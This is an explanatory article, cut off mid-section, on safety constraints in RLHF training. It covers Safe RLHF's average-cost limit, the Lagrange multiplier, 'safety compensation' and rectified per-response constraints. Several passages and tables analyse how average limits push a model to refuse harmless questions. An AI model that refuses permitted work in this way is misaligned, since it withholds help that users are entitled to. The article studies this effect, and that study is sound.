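# Average and Per-Prompt Safety Constraints in Language-Model Training

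## How a language model is trained to be helpful within a safety limit

Safety constraints in language-model training are limits on how harmful a model's responses may be. A company that fine-tunes a chat model wants it to be as helpful as possible, but helpful answers to some requests would hurt someone. Constrained training makes the model as helpful as it can be while keeping harm within a set limit. The limit may apply to the average harm across all responses, or to each prompt or each response separately, and this choice affects which unsafe answers the model still gives after training.

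The usual reference for average safety constraints is Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) presented it as, to their knowledge, the first method to combine reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with safe reinforcement learning. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its responses, while safe reinforcement learning maximises a reward while keeping a cost under a limit.

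### Policies, preferences and the KL penalty

A prompt, x, is the text that a user gives the model, and a response, y, is the text that comes back. The model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response:

π(y|x) = π(a₁|x) · π(a₂|x, a₁) · … · π(a_T|x, a₁, …, a_{T−1})

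where a₁ to a_T are the tokens. The policy, π, is the model seen in this way, as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, given the prompt. One prompt can therefore draw a harmless response on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model, as their starting point partly because it behaves like this.

To improve a policy, a developer needs a score for its responses, and preference data supply one. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to a numerical score R for each response:

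P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The reward model is a neural network that computes R(x,y), and Dai and colleagues built theirs by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They fitted it by minimising

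L_R = −E[log σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l))]

where y_w is the response that the annotator preferred, y_l is the other one, and E is the average over the data. The loss falls as the recorded choices become more probable under the model. Only differences between scores enter it. Add 100 to the score of every response to one prompt and the loss does not move, so a reward of zero has no particular meaning.

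A policy that chases the reward without restraint can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The KL penalty is a charge for drifting. It compares the policy with a reference model, π_ref, which is the model as it stood when this stage of training began:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

with the average taken over prompts and over responses from π. The quantity is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model contributes log 10, about 2.3, and at a weight of β = 0.1 (the value in Safe RLHF) that costs 0.23 points of reward. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the charge: it keeps the model close to where it started, and it limits over-optimisation of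 a reward model that may be inaccurate. Ordinary RLHF then maximises E[R(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), and safety enters only so far as annotators thought of it when they picked the better response.

### Two sets of judgements

Safe RLHF set out to remove that last dependence. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses, and another starts on a careful plan. The plan is more helpful because it does what the user asked, but the refusal is safer. An annotator who must pick a single winner has to weigh helpfulness against harm privately, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

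Safe RLHF has annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, following a scheme from its sibling project *BeaverTails* (2023). Annotators first label each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, and a pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories. They then rank the two responses to each question once on each criterion. Separate rankings modestly improved agreement between annotators, to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, from 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

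A larger dataset from the same university gives more evidence for judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for 19 harm categories and three levels of severity, and 166,800 preference comparisons. They trained two versions of each of three Alpaca models, one on separate judgements and one on single overall judgements. For the model built on Llama 2, the version trained on separate judgements beat the original model on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, against 88.6% for the version trained on overall judgements. For the oldest model, the figures were nearly level, at 86.5% and 86.1%. Helpfulness improved more with separate judgements for all three models. However, the training method also differed, with Safe RLHF used for separate judgements and ordinary RLHF for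 overall ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the annotation scheme.

### A cost model whose zero means something

Dai and colleagues use the harmlessness data to train a second scorer, the cost model C(x,y), in which a higher number means more harm. If they had fitted it from rankings alone, its zero point would have been arbitrary, like the reward model's. A limit such as "cost at most zero" would then be meaningless, because all the scores for a prompt could be shifted up or down without changing the rankings. The shift could also differ from prompt to prompt, so an average over prompts would mix scores with no common zero point.

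The safe/unsafe labels fix the origin. Write s = +1 for a response labelled unsafe and s = −1 for one labelled safe, and let y_w now be the more harmful of the pair. The loss is

L_C = −E[log σ(C(x,y_w) − C(x,y_l))] − E[log σ(s_w·C(x,y_w)) + log σ(s_l·C(x,y_l))]

The first term is again a Bradley-Terry loss, which trains the cost model to give the more harmful response a higher cost. The second term is small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones. Dai and colleagues interpret it through an imaginary response y₀ on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with C(x,y₀) = 0. Each safety label then acts as another paired comparison, in which an unsafe response is more harmful than y₀ and a safe response is less harmful.

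On this reading, σ(C(x,y)) is the model's estimate of the probability that a response is worse than the borderline case. A cost of −10 puts that probability below one in 20,000, and a cost of −3 puts it at about 5%. How far a cost falls below zero also depends on how annotators ranked safe responses against each other. The conference version of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that both responses were safe in 27,639 of 33,300 pairs in the third round of data collection, up from 12,811 of 31,335 in the first. The cost model therefore learned a good deal about degrees of safety among responses that people already considered acceptable.

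The cost model placed 95.62% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but about 85% in the second and third, misplacing roughly one response in seven. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to grade responses for safety and found that, for their own cost model, zero fell between the highest unsafe grade and the grade above it. This supports using zero as a boundary on average, though individual scores scatter around it. Any limit on cost, averaged or not, applies only to the cost model's scores.

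### The constrained problem and its solution

With both scorers in place, the training problem is

maximise E[R(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ 0

where the averages run over prompts from the training set and over the policy's responses to them. The second part is the expected safety constraint. The reward is there to stop the policy from meeting the limit by refusing everything, since a refusal usually has a low cost but helps nobody. Dai and colleagues also include an adjustable margin d, so that the constraint becomes J_C ≤ 0 with J_C = E[C(x,y)] + d. They set d to 0 in their first round of training and to 3 in the next two, which required an average cost of −3 or lower.

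Gradient methods do not handle a hard limit directly, so Safe RLHF converts it into a penalty of adjustable weight. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, here written μ (the paper uses λ). With J_R for the average reward, the problem becomes

min over the policy, max over μ ≥ 0, of −J_R + μ·J_C

If the average cost is above the limit, J_C is positive and a larger μ makes the total worse without bound, so the policy has to bring the cost down. If there is room to spare, the best μ is zero and the policy can pursue reward alone. In practice training alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

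1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward and cost models score each finished response. Each token also incurs its share of the KL penalty.
3. Auxiliary networks, the critics, predict the reward and cost to expect at each point in the response. Comparing outcomes with these predictions gives each token an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse things went than expected.
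4. The policy shifts probability toward tokens with a good combined advantage, which counts the reward positively and the cost negatively with weight μ.
5. The multiplier moves up or down according to the average cost.

Step 4 uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability before the update, and A its advantage. For the reward, PPO maximises the average of

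min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.1, as in Safe RLHF, a well-performing token brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 10%. Safe RLHF forms a similar clipped term for the cost, and adds a separate loss on ordinary instruction-and-answer examples so that the model does not lose its general ability.

One detail of the bookkeeping explains how μ acts. Safe RLHF subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward, adds the other half to the cost, and divides the combined signal by 1 + μ. Leaving the clipping aside, and writing K for the log-ratio of a response under the policy and the reference model, the signal for that response is

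[R − (β/2)K − μ(C + (β/2)K)]/(1 + μ) = (R − μC)/(1 + μ) − (β/2)K

Changing μ therefore shifts weight between helpfulness and harm without affecting the pull toward the reference model. At μ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at μ = 9, cost has nine-tenths of the weight.

The multiplier itself follows the rule

ln μ_{k+1} = ln μ_k + α·μ_k·J_C

where k counts updates, α is a learning rate and a moving average of recent cost scores stands in for J_C. This is a gradient step on the logarithm of μ, and it is the same as multiplying μ by e^(α·μ·J_C). Take the first-round settings, μ = 1, α = 0.01 and d = 0. An average cost of 5 raises μ to about 1.051, and an average cost of −5 lowers it to about 0.951.

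Textbook versions of the update add to the multiplier instead of multiplying it. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives the common form, in which the new multiplier is the old one plus a learning rate times the violation, cut off at zero. The logarithmic rule never reaches zero and needs no cut-off, but it changes μ slowly when μ is small. At μ = 0.1, an average cost of 5 raises μ only to about 0.1005, while the additive rule with the same learning rate would raise it to 0.15. If a model has stayed well within its limit for a long time, the multiplier could therefore be slow to respond to a new violation. *Lagrangian Methods* also warns that these methods are sensitive to the starting multiplier and the learning rate. Setting either too high sacrifices reward, and setting either too low allows violations. Dai and colleagues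 changed both values between their first and second rounds.

Dai and colleagues compared the moving weight with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the responses. Over three full rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that annotators marked harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45%. That drop reflects the whole pipeline, including fresh annotation and, from the second round, prompts that researchers wrote to elicit unsafe responses.

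### The starting point for later work

Three years later, Safe RLHF is still the starting point for new work. Peng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) use it as a baseline, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from the same objective and multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the logarithmic update to models that also take images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on the method but criticizes it for offering no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents the constrained problem as background, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses Alpaca-7B with a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF.

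Dai and colleagues first wrote down a stricter problem, in which the cost had to be at most zero for every response the model can give to every prompt. They considered this guarantee hard to reach with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost as a surrogate. The multiplier's update therefore depends only on the average, not on which responses produced it. Peng and colleagues argue that a safe average does not guarantee safe responses, because very safe responses can offset unsafe ones, an effect they call safety compensation.

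## What a limit on average harm allows

### How very safe responses offset unsafe ones

Suppose a model gives two responses, with costs of −10 and +5. The second is unsafe, but the average cost is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero. Peng and colleagues use this case to illustrate safety compensation, which they called safety interference in the first version of their paper.

If a model gives only these two kinds of response and a share p of them are unsafe, the average cost is 5p − 10(1 − p), so up to two-thirds of responses can be unsafe before the average exceeds zero. In general, if safe responses lie s points below zero and unsafe ones lie u points above it, the limit permits an unsafe share of up to s/(s + u). Making the safe responses even safer raises this share. For example, lowering their cost from −10 to −20 raises it from 67% to 80%.

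Peng and colleagues compare the set of models that meet the expected safety constraint with the set that meet the every-response constraint. The second set lies inside the first, because if every cost is at or below zero, the average is too. The model with costs of −10 and +5 belongs only to the larger set. Constrained training looks for the model with the highest reward in the allowed set, so if an unsafe response brings a lot of reward, the best model in the larger set will probably give it.

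Compensation requires either negative costs or a threshold above zero. If no cost can be negative, an average of zero requires every cost to be zero, because nothing could offset a positive one. A positive threshold allows some harm even without negative costs. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, responses with a cost of 5 can make up 2% of the total if the rest have a cost of zero. The cost model in Safe RLHF gives some responses negative scores, so it allows compensation. Peng and colleagues' rectification replaces every negative cost with zero, which removes the offset.

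In their tests, models with low average costs still gave unsafe responses. Beaver-v1.0, a version of Alpaca-7B that Dai and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF, had an average cost of −12.50 on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, but only 90.58% of its responses had a cost of zero or less. SACPO, a 2024 method from Wachi and colleagues that also constrains the average, reached about −6.9 with roughly three-quarters of responses safe. These scores came from the cost model that Dai and colleagues had used to train Beaver, so Beaver's unsafe responses were unsafe even by the standard used in its own training.

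Peng and colleagues also give two examples. When a user asks for good reasons to kill a person, Beaver-v1.0 replies that it can think of none and explains the harm killing does. When a user asks why a prank video about snatching a police officer's gun and leaving a breadstick in the holster would attract views, the model does not warn that the stunt is dangerous and possibly illegal. The examples illustrate uneven safety, but they cannot show that the good answer caused the bad one. A model might also fail on the second prompt because its training data contained few like it. Working out which policy is best under an average constraint helps show that the average itself permits such failures.

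### The best policy under an average constraint

For a fixed Lagrange multiplier μ, the training objective is E[R − μC] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). If the policy can be any set of probabilities, this splits into a separate problem for each prompt, because the probabilities for one prompt place no restriction on those for another. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

Σ_y π(y|x) · [R(x,y) − μC(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

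with the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. This happens when R − μC − β·log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every response to the prompt, and solving for π gives

π_μ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x,y) − μC(x,y))/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* both derive this formula. Each response starts with its probability under the reference model and gains or loses according to its reward minus μ times its cost. The multiplier has one value for all prompts, and training sets it so that the average over all of them meets the limit.

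In an invented example, half of the prompts are benign and half are harmful. The reference model gives each prompt's two possible responses equal probability, and β = 1. The scores do not come from a real cost model.

| Prompt and response | R | C | Probability with no limit | Probability with average cost at most 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign: helpful answer | 2 | −1 | 88% | 65% |
| Benign: refusal | 0 | −6 | 12% | 35% |
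| Harmful: compliance | 3 | 4 | 95% | 79% |
| Harmful: refusal | 0 | −2 | 5% | 21% |

The formula gives a probability of σ(2 − 5μ) for answering the benign prompt and σ(3 − 6μ) for complying with the harmful one, where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. With no limit, μ is zero and the average cost is 1.06. Raising μ to about 0.277 brings the average cost to zero. The benign prompt then has an average cost of −2.75 and the harmful prompt +2.75, so the policy meets the expected safety constraint exactly while complying with the harmful prompt 79% of the time.

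The policy still complies because compliance earns 3 points more reward than the alternative. Compliance also adds 6 points of cost, so it remains the more likely response until μ passes 0.5, and the limit can be met with a smaller μ. The exponential is also never zero, so at any finite μ the policy keeps some probability on every unsafe response that the reference model could give.

Refusals of the benign prompt rise for a different reason. The helpful answer is already safe, with a cost of −1, but a refusal has a cost of −6, so each extra refusal lowers the average as much as an equally large real improvement in safety would. In the example, the rise in benign refusals accounts for 55% of the fall in average cost. These refusals make the model less helpful on a harmless question while offsetting part of the cost of continuing to answer a harmful one.

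Refusing the benign prompt lowers reward by 2 points and cost by 5, which gives up 0.4 points of reward for each point of cost saved. Refusing the harmful prompt lowers reward by 3 points and cost by 6, which gives up 0.5. A policy optimized only for reward and cost would therefore refuse the benign prompt first. The KL penalty softens this trade, but at β = 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, it has little effect. The best policy then complies with 99.6% of harmful requests and refuses 60% of benign ones.

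The effect of the limit also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the training set. If that share were 10% instead of half, the average cost with no limit would be −1.06. The constraint would already hold, so the best multiplier would be zero and the policy would comply with 95% of harmful requests. The same happens in this example whenever the share is below about 30%. A developer who adds ordinary questions, perhaps to keep the model helpful, can therefore loosen the limit on harmful ones without changing the threshold.

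Under an average constraint, zero is also no longer a meaningful safety threshold for individual responses. Adding 5 to both costs of the benign prompt and subtracting 5 from both costs of the harmful one gives the helpful answer a cost of 4, which counts as unsafe, and compliance with the harmful request a cost of −1, which counts as safe. The best policy does not change, because the shifts cancel in the average and, within each prompt, in Z(x). The safe/unsafe labels that set the cost model's zero therefore affect the solution only through one overall total.

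### Why developers constrain the average anyway

The main argument for the average constraint is that it turns an enormous problem into a search for one number. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) relax the every-response constraint to an average, as Dai and colleagues did before them, because the every-response version is hard to enforce with a neural network. With responses of up to 512 tokens and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the number of separate constraints for a single prompt would have more than 2,000 digits, whereas the average constraint is one inequality.

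The limit on average harm is also mathematically convenient because it is linear in the policy. If a developer mixes two policies half and half, the mixture's average harm is exactly halfway between theirs. The objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Strong duality therefore holds if at least one policy has average harm strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). This means that finding the best policy for each multiplier, and then the multiplier with the lowest resulting value, gives the same answer as solving the original constrained problem. Slater's condition is easy to accept here because, as Du and colleagues point out, a model that refuses harmful questions would satisfy it, even if it were less helpful.

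With a threshold of zero, the function of μ to minimise is

g(μ) = β · E_x[log E_{y∼π_ref} exp((R(x,y) − μC(x,y))/β)]

This is the dual function, and its slope at any μ is minus the average cost of the best policy for that μ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the average cost never rises as μ grows, so a binary search can find the right μ. In the example, the average cost is 1.06 at μ = 0 and −1.56 at μ = 0.5. At the midpoint, μ = 0.25, it is 0.15, so the right μ lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and further halving converges to 0.277.

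The proof also shows that as μ rises, the average cost falls at a rate of 1/β times the variance of cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts. A prompt therefore contributes most to the reduction when the policy splits its probability between responses with very different costs, whether or not any of them is unsafe. At μ = 0.277, the variance is 5.7 for the benign prompt and 5.9 for the harmful one, so almost half the effect of the next small increase in μ would come from refusing harmless questions.

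Huang and colleagues use the dual function to avoid alternating between policy and multiplier updates, as Safe RLHF does. g(μ) depends only on averages over responses from the reference model, which already exists, so a developer can sample and score those responses once and find the best multiplier before training anything. The second stage is then ordinary RLHF with a single combined reward. They call this one-shot alignment because the language model needs training only once. They argue that the usual alternating updates do not necessarily converge, and that training a large model again for each new multiplier takes a lot of compute. The developer can also reuse the scored responses for other values of β and other limits.

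They checked the first stage on 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with samples of 128 responses from Alpaca-7B. The safety score was the output of the Safe RLHF cost model with its sign reversed. The scores appeared to be bounded, the dual function curved upward around its minimum as the theory requires, and a standard gradient method converged quickly for several limits.

Their constraint differs slightly in requiring the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin. Adding the same amount to the safety scores of all responses to a prompt therefore does not affect the constraint, which is useful when preference data do not determine each prompt's zero point. The constraint also cannot distinguish a prompt whose responses are all safe from one whose responses are all unsafe if the score differences between responses are the same.

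The closed-form policy requires a model that can give any response any probability, which a neural network can only approximate. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained problem can stop being convex when the policy is a network with a fixed set of parameters. They also criticise Huang and colleagues for assuming that the best policy under the true costs still meets the limit under the learned cost model, an assumption that is hard to verify.

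*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* bounds the error in a multiplier estimated from a finite sample. The error shrinks as the number of prompts and responses grows, but one constant in the bound grows exponentially as β falls. At the small values of β common in practice, the bound may be too loose to be useful for a sample of realistic size.

Du and colleagues prove that, with enough training rounds and preference data that cover the relevant responses well, their algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best reward and to satisfying the limit. The guarantee covers only average harm, so a policy could satisfy the limit and still behave like the one in the example. Strong duality likewise ensures that training solves the averaged problem correctly, but not that the averaged problem is the right one to solve. Still, Peng and colleagues concede that strong duality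 is likely to fail for the every-response constraint, so replacing the average limit with that constraint means losing much of this theory.

### Could a tighter threshold solve the problem?

Lowering the threshold below zero reduces unsafe responses, so a defender of average constraints can reply that zero is too lenient. If a model still gives too many unsafe responses, the developer can require an average of −3, as Dai and colleagues did in their later rounds, or lower. In Peng and colleagues' two-response case, moving the threshold from 0 to −3 cuts the highest permitted unsafe share from 67% to 47%. The share reaches zero only at a threshold of −10, where every response has to be as safe as the safest one.

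The closed-form policy gives the following results in the four-response example, again with β = 1 and equal numbers of benign and harmful prompts.

| Threshold on average cost | Multiplier μ | Compliance on harmful prompt | Refusals on benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% | 12% |
| 0 | 0.277 | 79% | 35% |
| −1 | 0.426 | 61% | 53% |
| −2 | 0.561 | 41% | 69% |
| −3 | 0.731 | 20% | 84% |
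| −3.96 | 1.333 | 0.7% | 99% |

Tightening the threshold reduces compliance with the harmful prompt, but it also removes nearly all the helpfulness on the benign one. A policy that refused everything would have an average cost of −4, so a threshold tight enough to cut harmful compliance to 0.7% forces the policy to refuse almost always.

This result depends on the assumption that the cost model scores a refusal of the benign prompt 5 points below a helpful answer that is already safe. That gap is nearly as large as the 6-point gap between refusing and complying on the harmful prompt, so a single multiplier pushes the language model toward refusal almost equally hard on both prompts. If the benign refusal also had a cost of −1, the multiplier would have no effect on the benign prompt. Harmful compliance could then fall to 0.7% while benign refusals stayed at 12%, and the defender's reply would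 succeed. A gap of 1 point would put benign refusals at 34%, and a gap of 2 points at 66%.

Whether tightening the limit makes the model less helpful therefore depends on how the cost model ranks refusals against good answers to harmless questions. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model partly on rankings between pairs of safe responses, so it can score a refusal and a good answer differently even when both are safe. The size of that difference on harmless prompts has to be measured and cannot be determined from the example.

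*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* provides some evidence, because raising the multiplier above its best value amounts to tightening the threshold. Its method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. In the simplest version, the model writes several responses to each prompt and LARA selects the one with the highest R − μC. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the calibrated multiplier was 0.6. With smaller values, average cost exceeded the limit, while larger values met the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Raising the multiplier to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made the responses only slightly less harmful, according to separate reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, however, its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed with the multiplier. Those two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared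 with 0.13 for the scores from the reward and cost models, so GPT-4o-mini may have been judging general quality instead of two separate properties.

Du and colleagues vary the threshold directly. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the closed-form policy so that a model can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They first train one model on helpfulness comparisons, then use it to train another on harmfulness comparisons with a given multiplier. To adjust the threshold, they start from a model trained at μ = 2 and update both the policy and the multiplier for 20 more steps. They use one cost model from the Safe RLHF project to guide these updates and a different one to score the results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set.

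| Threshold in training | Average cost on test set | Average reward on test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |

As in the example, each tighter threshold lowered both cost and reward. From the loosest setting to the tightest, cost fell by 8.1 points and reward by 14.0. But the results are erratic. Lowering the threshold by only 0.005, from 1.5 to 1.495, coincided with a 5.7-point fall in reward, which is hard to attribute to the threshold alone. Training and testing used different cost models, so a training threshold of 1.4 has no direct equivalent on the test scale.

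Another result in the same paper makes the table harder to trust. With the multiplier fixed at 3, Du and colleagues report an average cost of −10.60 and an average reward of 0.14 on the same test set, with the same scoring models. Both are better than the adjustable version's results at 1.5, 1.495 or 1.4, although they describe the adjustable version, run at 1.495, as their stronger method. The collapse in reward may therefore be due more to those particular runs than to a general effect of tightening the limit.

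The ablation also does not measure refusals. A low average reward could equally come from refusals, vague answers or poor text. The test prompts are mostly about sensitive subjects, and Du and colleagues suggest that this is why GPT-4 tended to score safer models higher for helpfulness too. On such prompts, a refusal may be the best response available. Testing the prediction that tighter average limits produce needless refusals would require counting how many harmless prompts the model declines to answer.

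## What changes when every response must be safe

### A limit for each prompt and a limit for each response

A developer can give each prompt its own limit so that safe answers to one prompt can't offset unsafe answers to another. The prompt-average constraint requires the average cost of the model's responses to be at most zero for every prompt. In the running example, which has one benign and one harmful prompt, a model that complies with the harmful prompt a share p of the time has an average cost of 4p − 2(1 − p) for that prompt, which is at most zero when p is at most one-third. The best policy under this constraint therefore complies with the harmful prompt one time in three, compared with 79% of the time when the limit applied to the average over both prompts. It refuses the benign prompt 12% of the time, as it would with no limit, because both responses to that prompt have negative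 costs. All figures for the example, here and below, are calculated from its invented scores and are not experimental results.

Safe responses can still offset unsafe ones within a single prompt. Two refusals at −2 each offset one compliant answer at 4, so the limit permits compliance a third of the time. If the cost model scored the refusal at −8 instead, the limit would permit compliance two-thirds of the time. The constraint is also awkward to train with because each prompt needs its own multiplier (about 0.62 for the harmful prompt and zero for the benign one), and prompts outside the training set have none.

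The every-response constraint requires a cost of at most zero for every response the model can give to every prompt, so a safe response can't offset an unsafe one. Peng and colleagues describe their constraints as "imposed on every prompt", which could mean either version. Their formal definition covers every prompt-response pair, so they impose the every-response constraint.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, derive the best policy under this constraint:

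π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z_safe(x) if C(x,y) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

where Z_safe(x) makes the probabilities of the safe responses sum to one. This is the policy that ordinary RLHF would aim for, with the unsafe responses deleted and the safe ones scaled up to fill the gap. If one safe response was seven times as likely as another before the deletion, it still is afterwards. In the example, the model always refuses the harmful prompt and still refuses the benign one only 12% of the time.

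### Turning every constraint into one average

A developer cannot check the constraints one by one, because there are far too many possible responses. Some methods for constrained problems take a step and then project, which means moving to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraints. Peng and colleagues reject projection here because it would require a search through all possible responses, using a cost function that has no explicit formula. Instead, they use the rectified cost, {C}+ = max(C, 0). Their Theorem 1 states that the every-response problem is equivalent to

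min over the policy, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R(x,y)] + β·KL(π‖π_ref) + λ·E[{C(x,y)}+]

The proof takes four steps:

1. A response has a cost of at most zero exactly when its rectified cost is zero. The every-response constraint is therefore the same as requiring {C}+ = 0 for every response that the policy can give.
2. Rectified costs are never negative, so none of them can cancel another. Their average is zero only if every response with a positive probability has a rectified cost of zero. The single equation E[{C}+] = 0 therefore replaces all the separate constraints.
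3. Take any policy and let λ grow. If the policy has no violations, the last term stays at zero and the total is unchanged. If it has any, however rare or mild, the total rises without bound.
4. The outer minimisation avoids policies with an infinite total. It chooses among the remaining ones, which all satisfy the constraint, and picks the one with the highest reward after the KL penalty.

In step 2, the rectification {C}+ turns a requirement on every response into a requirement on an average. Reinforcement learning can work with an average because a batch of sampled responses is enough to estimate it. Without the rectification, steps 3 and 4 would give the ordinary average constraint.

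The penalty must rectify each cost before averaging. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead rectifies the average cost, so its penalty is λ·max(E[C], 0) when the threshold is zero. In the example, the policy that complies with 79% of harmful requests has an average cost of zero and so receives no penalty under this rule, although its average rectified cost is about 1.6. The paper states that its limit holds only in expectation, arguing that limiting each sample would mean optimising against the single worst violation, which would be brittle. That objection is weaker against the penalty in Theorem 1, which averages the violations and, at a moderate λ, is not dominated by the worst one.

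### Why λ only grows

Strong duality for the average constraint relied on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to be strictly below the limit. The rectified problem cannot meet this condition. Its constraint is E[{C}+] ≤ 0, and {C}+ is never negative, so no policy can have an average below zero. Even a model that refuses everything only reaches zero. Peng and colleagues therefore expect strong duality to fail.

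Slater's condition is sufficient for strong duality but not necessary, and there is no permanent gap for an ideal policy, which can take any probabilities. For the harmful prompt in the example, the best penalised value exceeds the best value under the constraint by log(1 + e^(3−4λ)). This difference is 0.007 at λ = 2 and shrinks toward zero as λ grows, so an ideal policy can come as close as desired to the constrained solution, although no finite λ produces it exactly. A neural network with a fixed set of parameters is not guaranteed to get this close.

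This changes what λ does during training. A Lagrange multiplier falls when there is room to spare, but in the rectified problem there never is any, and the update

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + α·E[{C(x,y)}+]

can raise λ or leave it alone but cannot lower it. Peng and colleagues therefore call λ a non-decreasing rectified penalty and not a Lagrange multiplier. In practice they also cap it, so that it does not grow too fast to control.

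The design comes from online convex optimisation, in which a learner makes a decision in each round and only then sees the loss and the constraint. Early work such as *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) required only that the constraint hold over the long term. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, pointed out that strictly safe decisions in some rounds could then cancel violations in others, which is safety compensation in another setting. They instead rectified each round's violation, squared it and added up the squares. Squaring penalises large violations heavily and small ones very little, since a violation of 10 counts as 100 and one of 0.1 as 0.01.

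Guo, Liu and colleagues dropped the square in *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* (2022). Three of them later worked on the language-model paper, which cites this work as its inspiration. The 2022 paper gives the example of a learner whose constraint values are −1000 in the first round and 1 in each of the next thousand. The learner breaks the constraint in every round but the first, yet the running total never exceeds zero. The rectified total, which counts only the positive values, is 1000.

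The penalty has to grow because a fixed weight on rectified violations can fail. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* shows that, in some problems, a fixed weight makes either the total violation or the regret (the extra loss compared with the best fixed decision) grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Guo and colleagues raise the penalty after every violation and also keep it above a floor that rises with the square root of the number of rounds. For a constraint that stays the same over time, they prove, without assuming Slater's condition, that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds and that total violation stays below a constant. According to *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024), the best known bound for the looser, long-term measure is also a constant, so forbidding compensation does not worsen the order of the best known bound in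 that setting.

These results do not apply directly to language models. Guo and colleagues assume that both the loss and the constraint are convex, and neither is convex in the parameters of a neural network. Their penalty also has a minimum that rises even when the constraint is satisfied, while the penalty in the language-model version is capped and has no rising minimum. Theorem 1 shows that the two problems have the same solution, but it does not guarantee that training will find it.

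In reinforcement learning, a constraint can similarly limit an agent's expected total cost, or it can be state-wise, meaning that it must hold in every state the agent visits. A robot limited only by its average distance from people could still hit someone. When a language model writes a response, each token leads to a new state, but the cost model scores only the finished text. The every-response constraint is thus a state-wise constraint on final states. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning Without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which an agent must stay within its limit even if its environment behaves in the worst way consistent with what the agent knows. The paper shows that strong duality generally fails there too, and it also uses a rectified method without a dual problem. The method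 was tested only in a simple grid world.

### The running example with rectified costs

For a fixed λ, the best policy has the same form as under an average constraint, with {C}+ in place of C:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x,y) − λ·{C(x,y)}+)/β) / Z(x)

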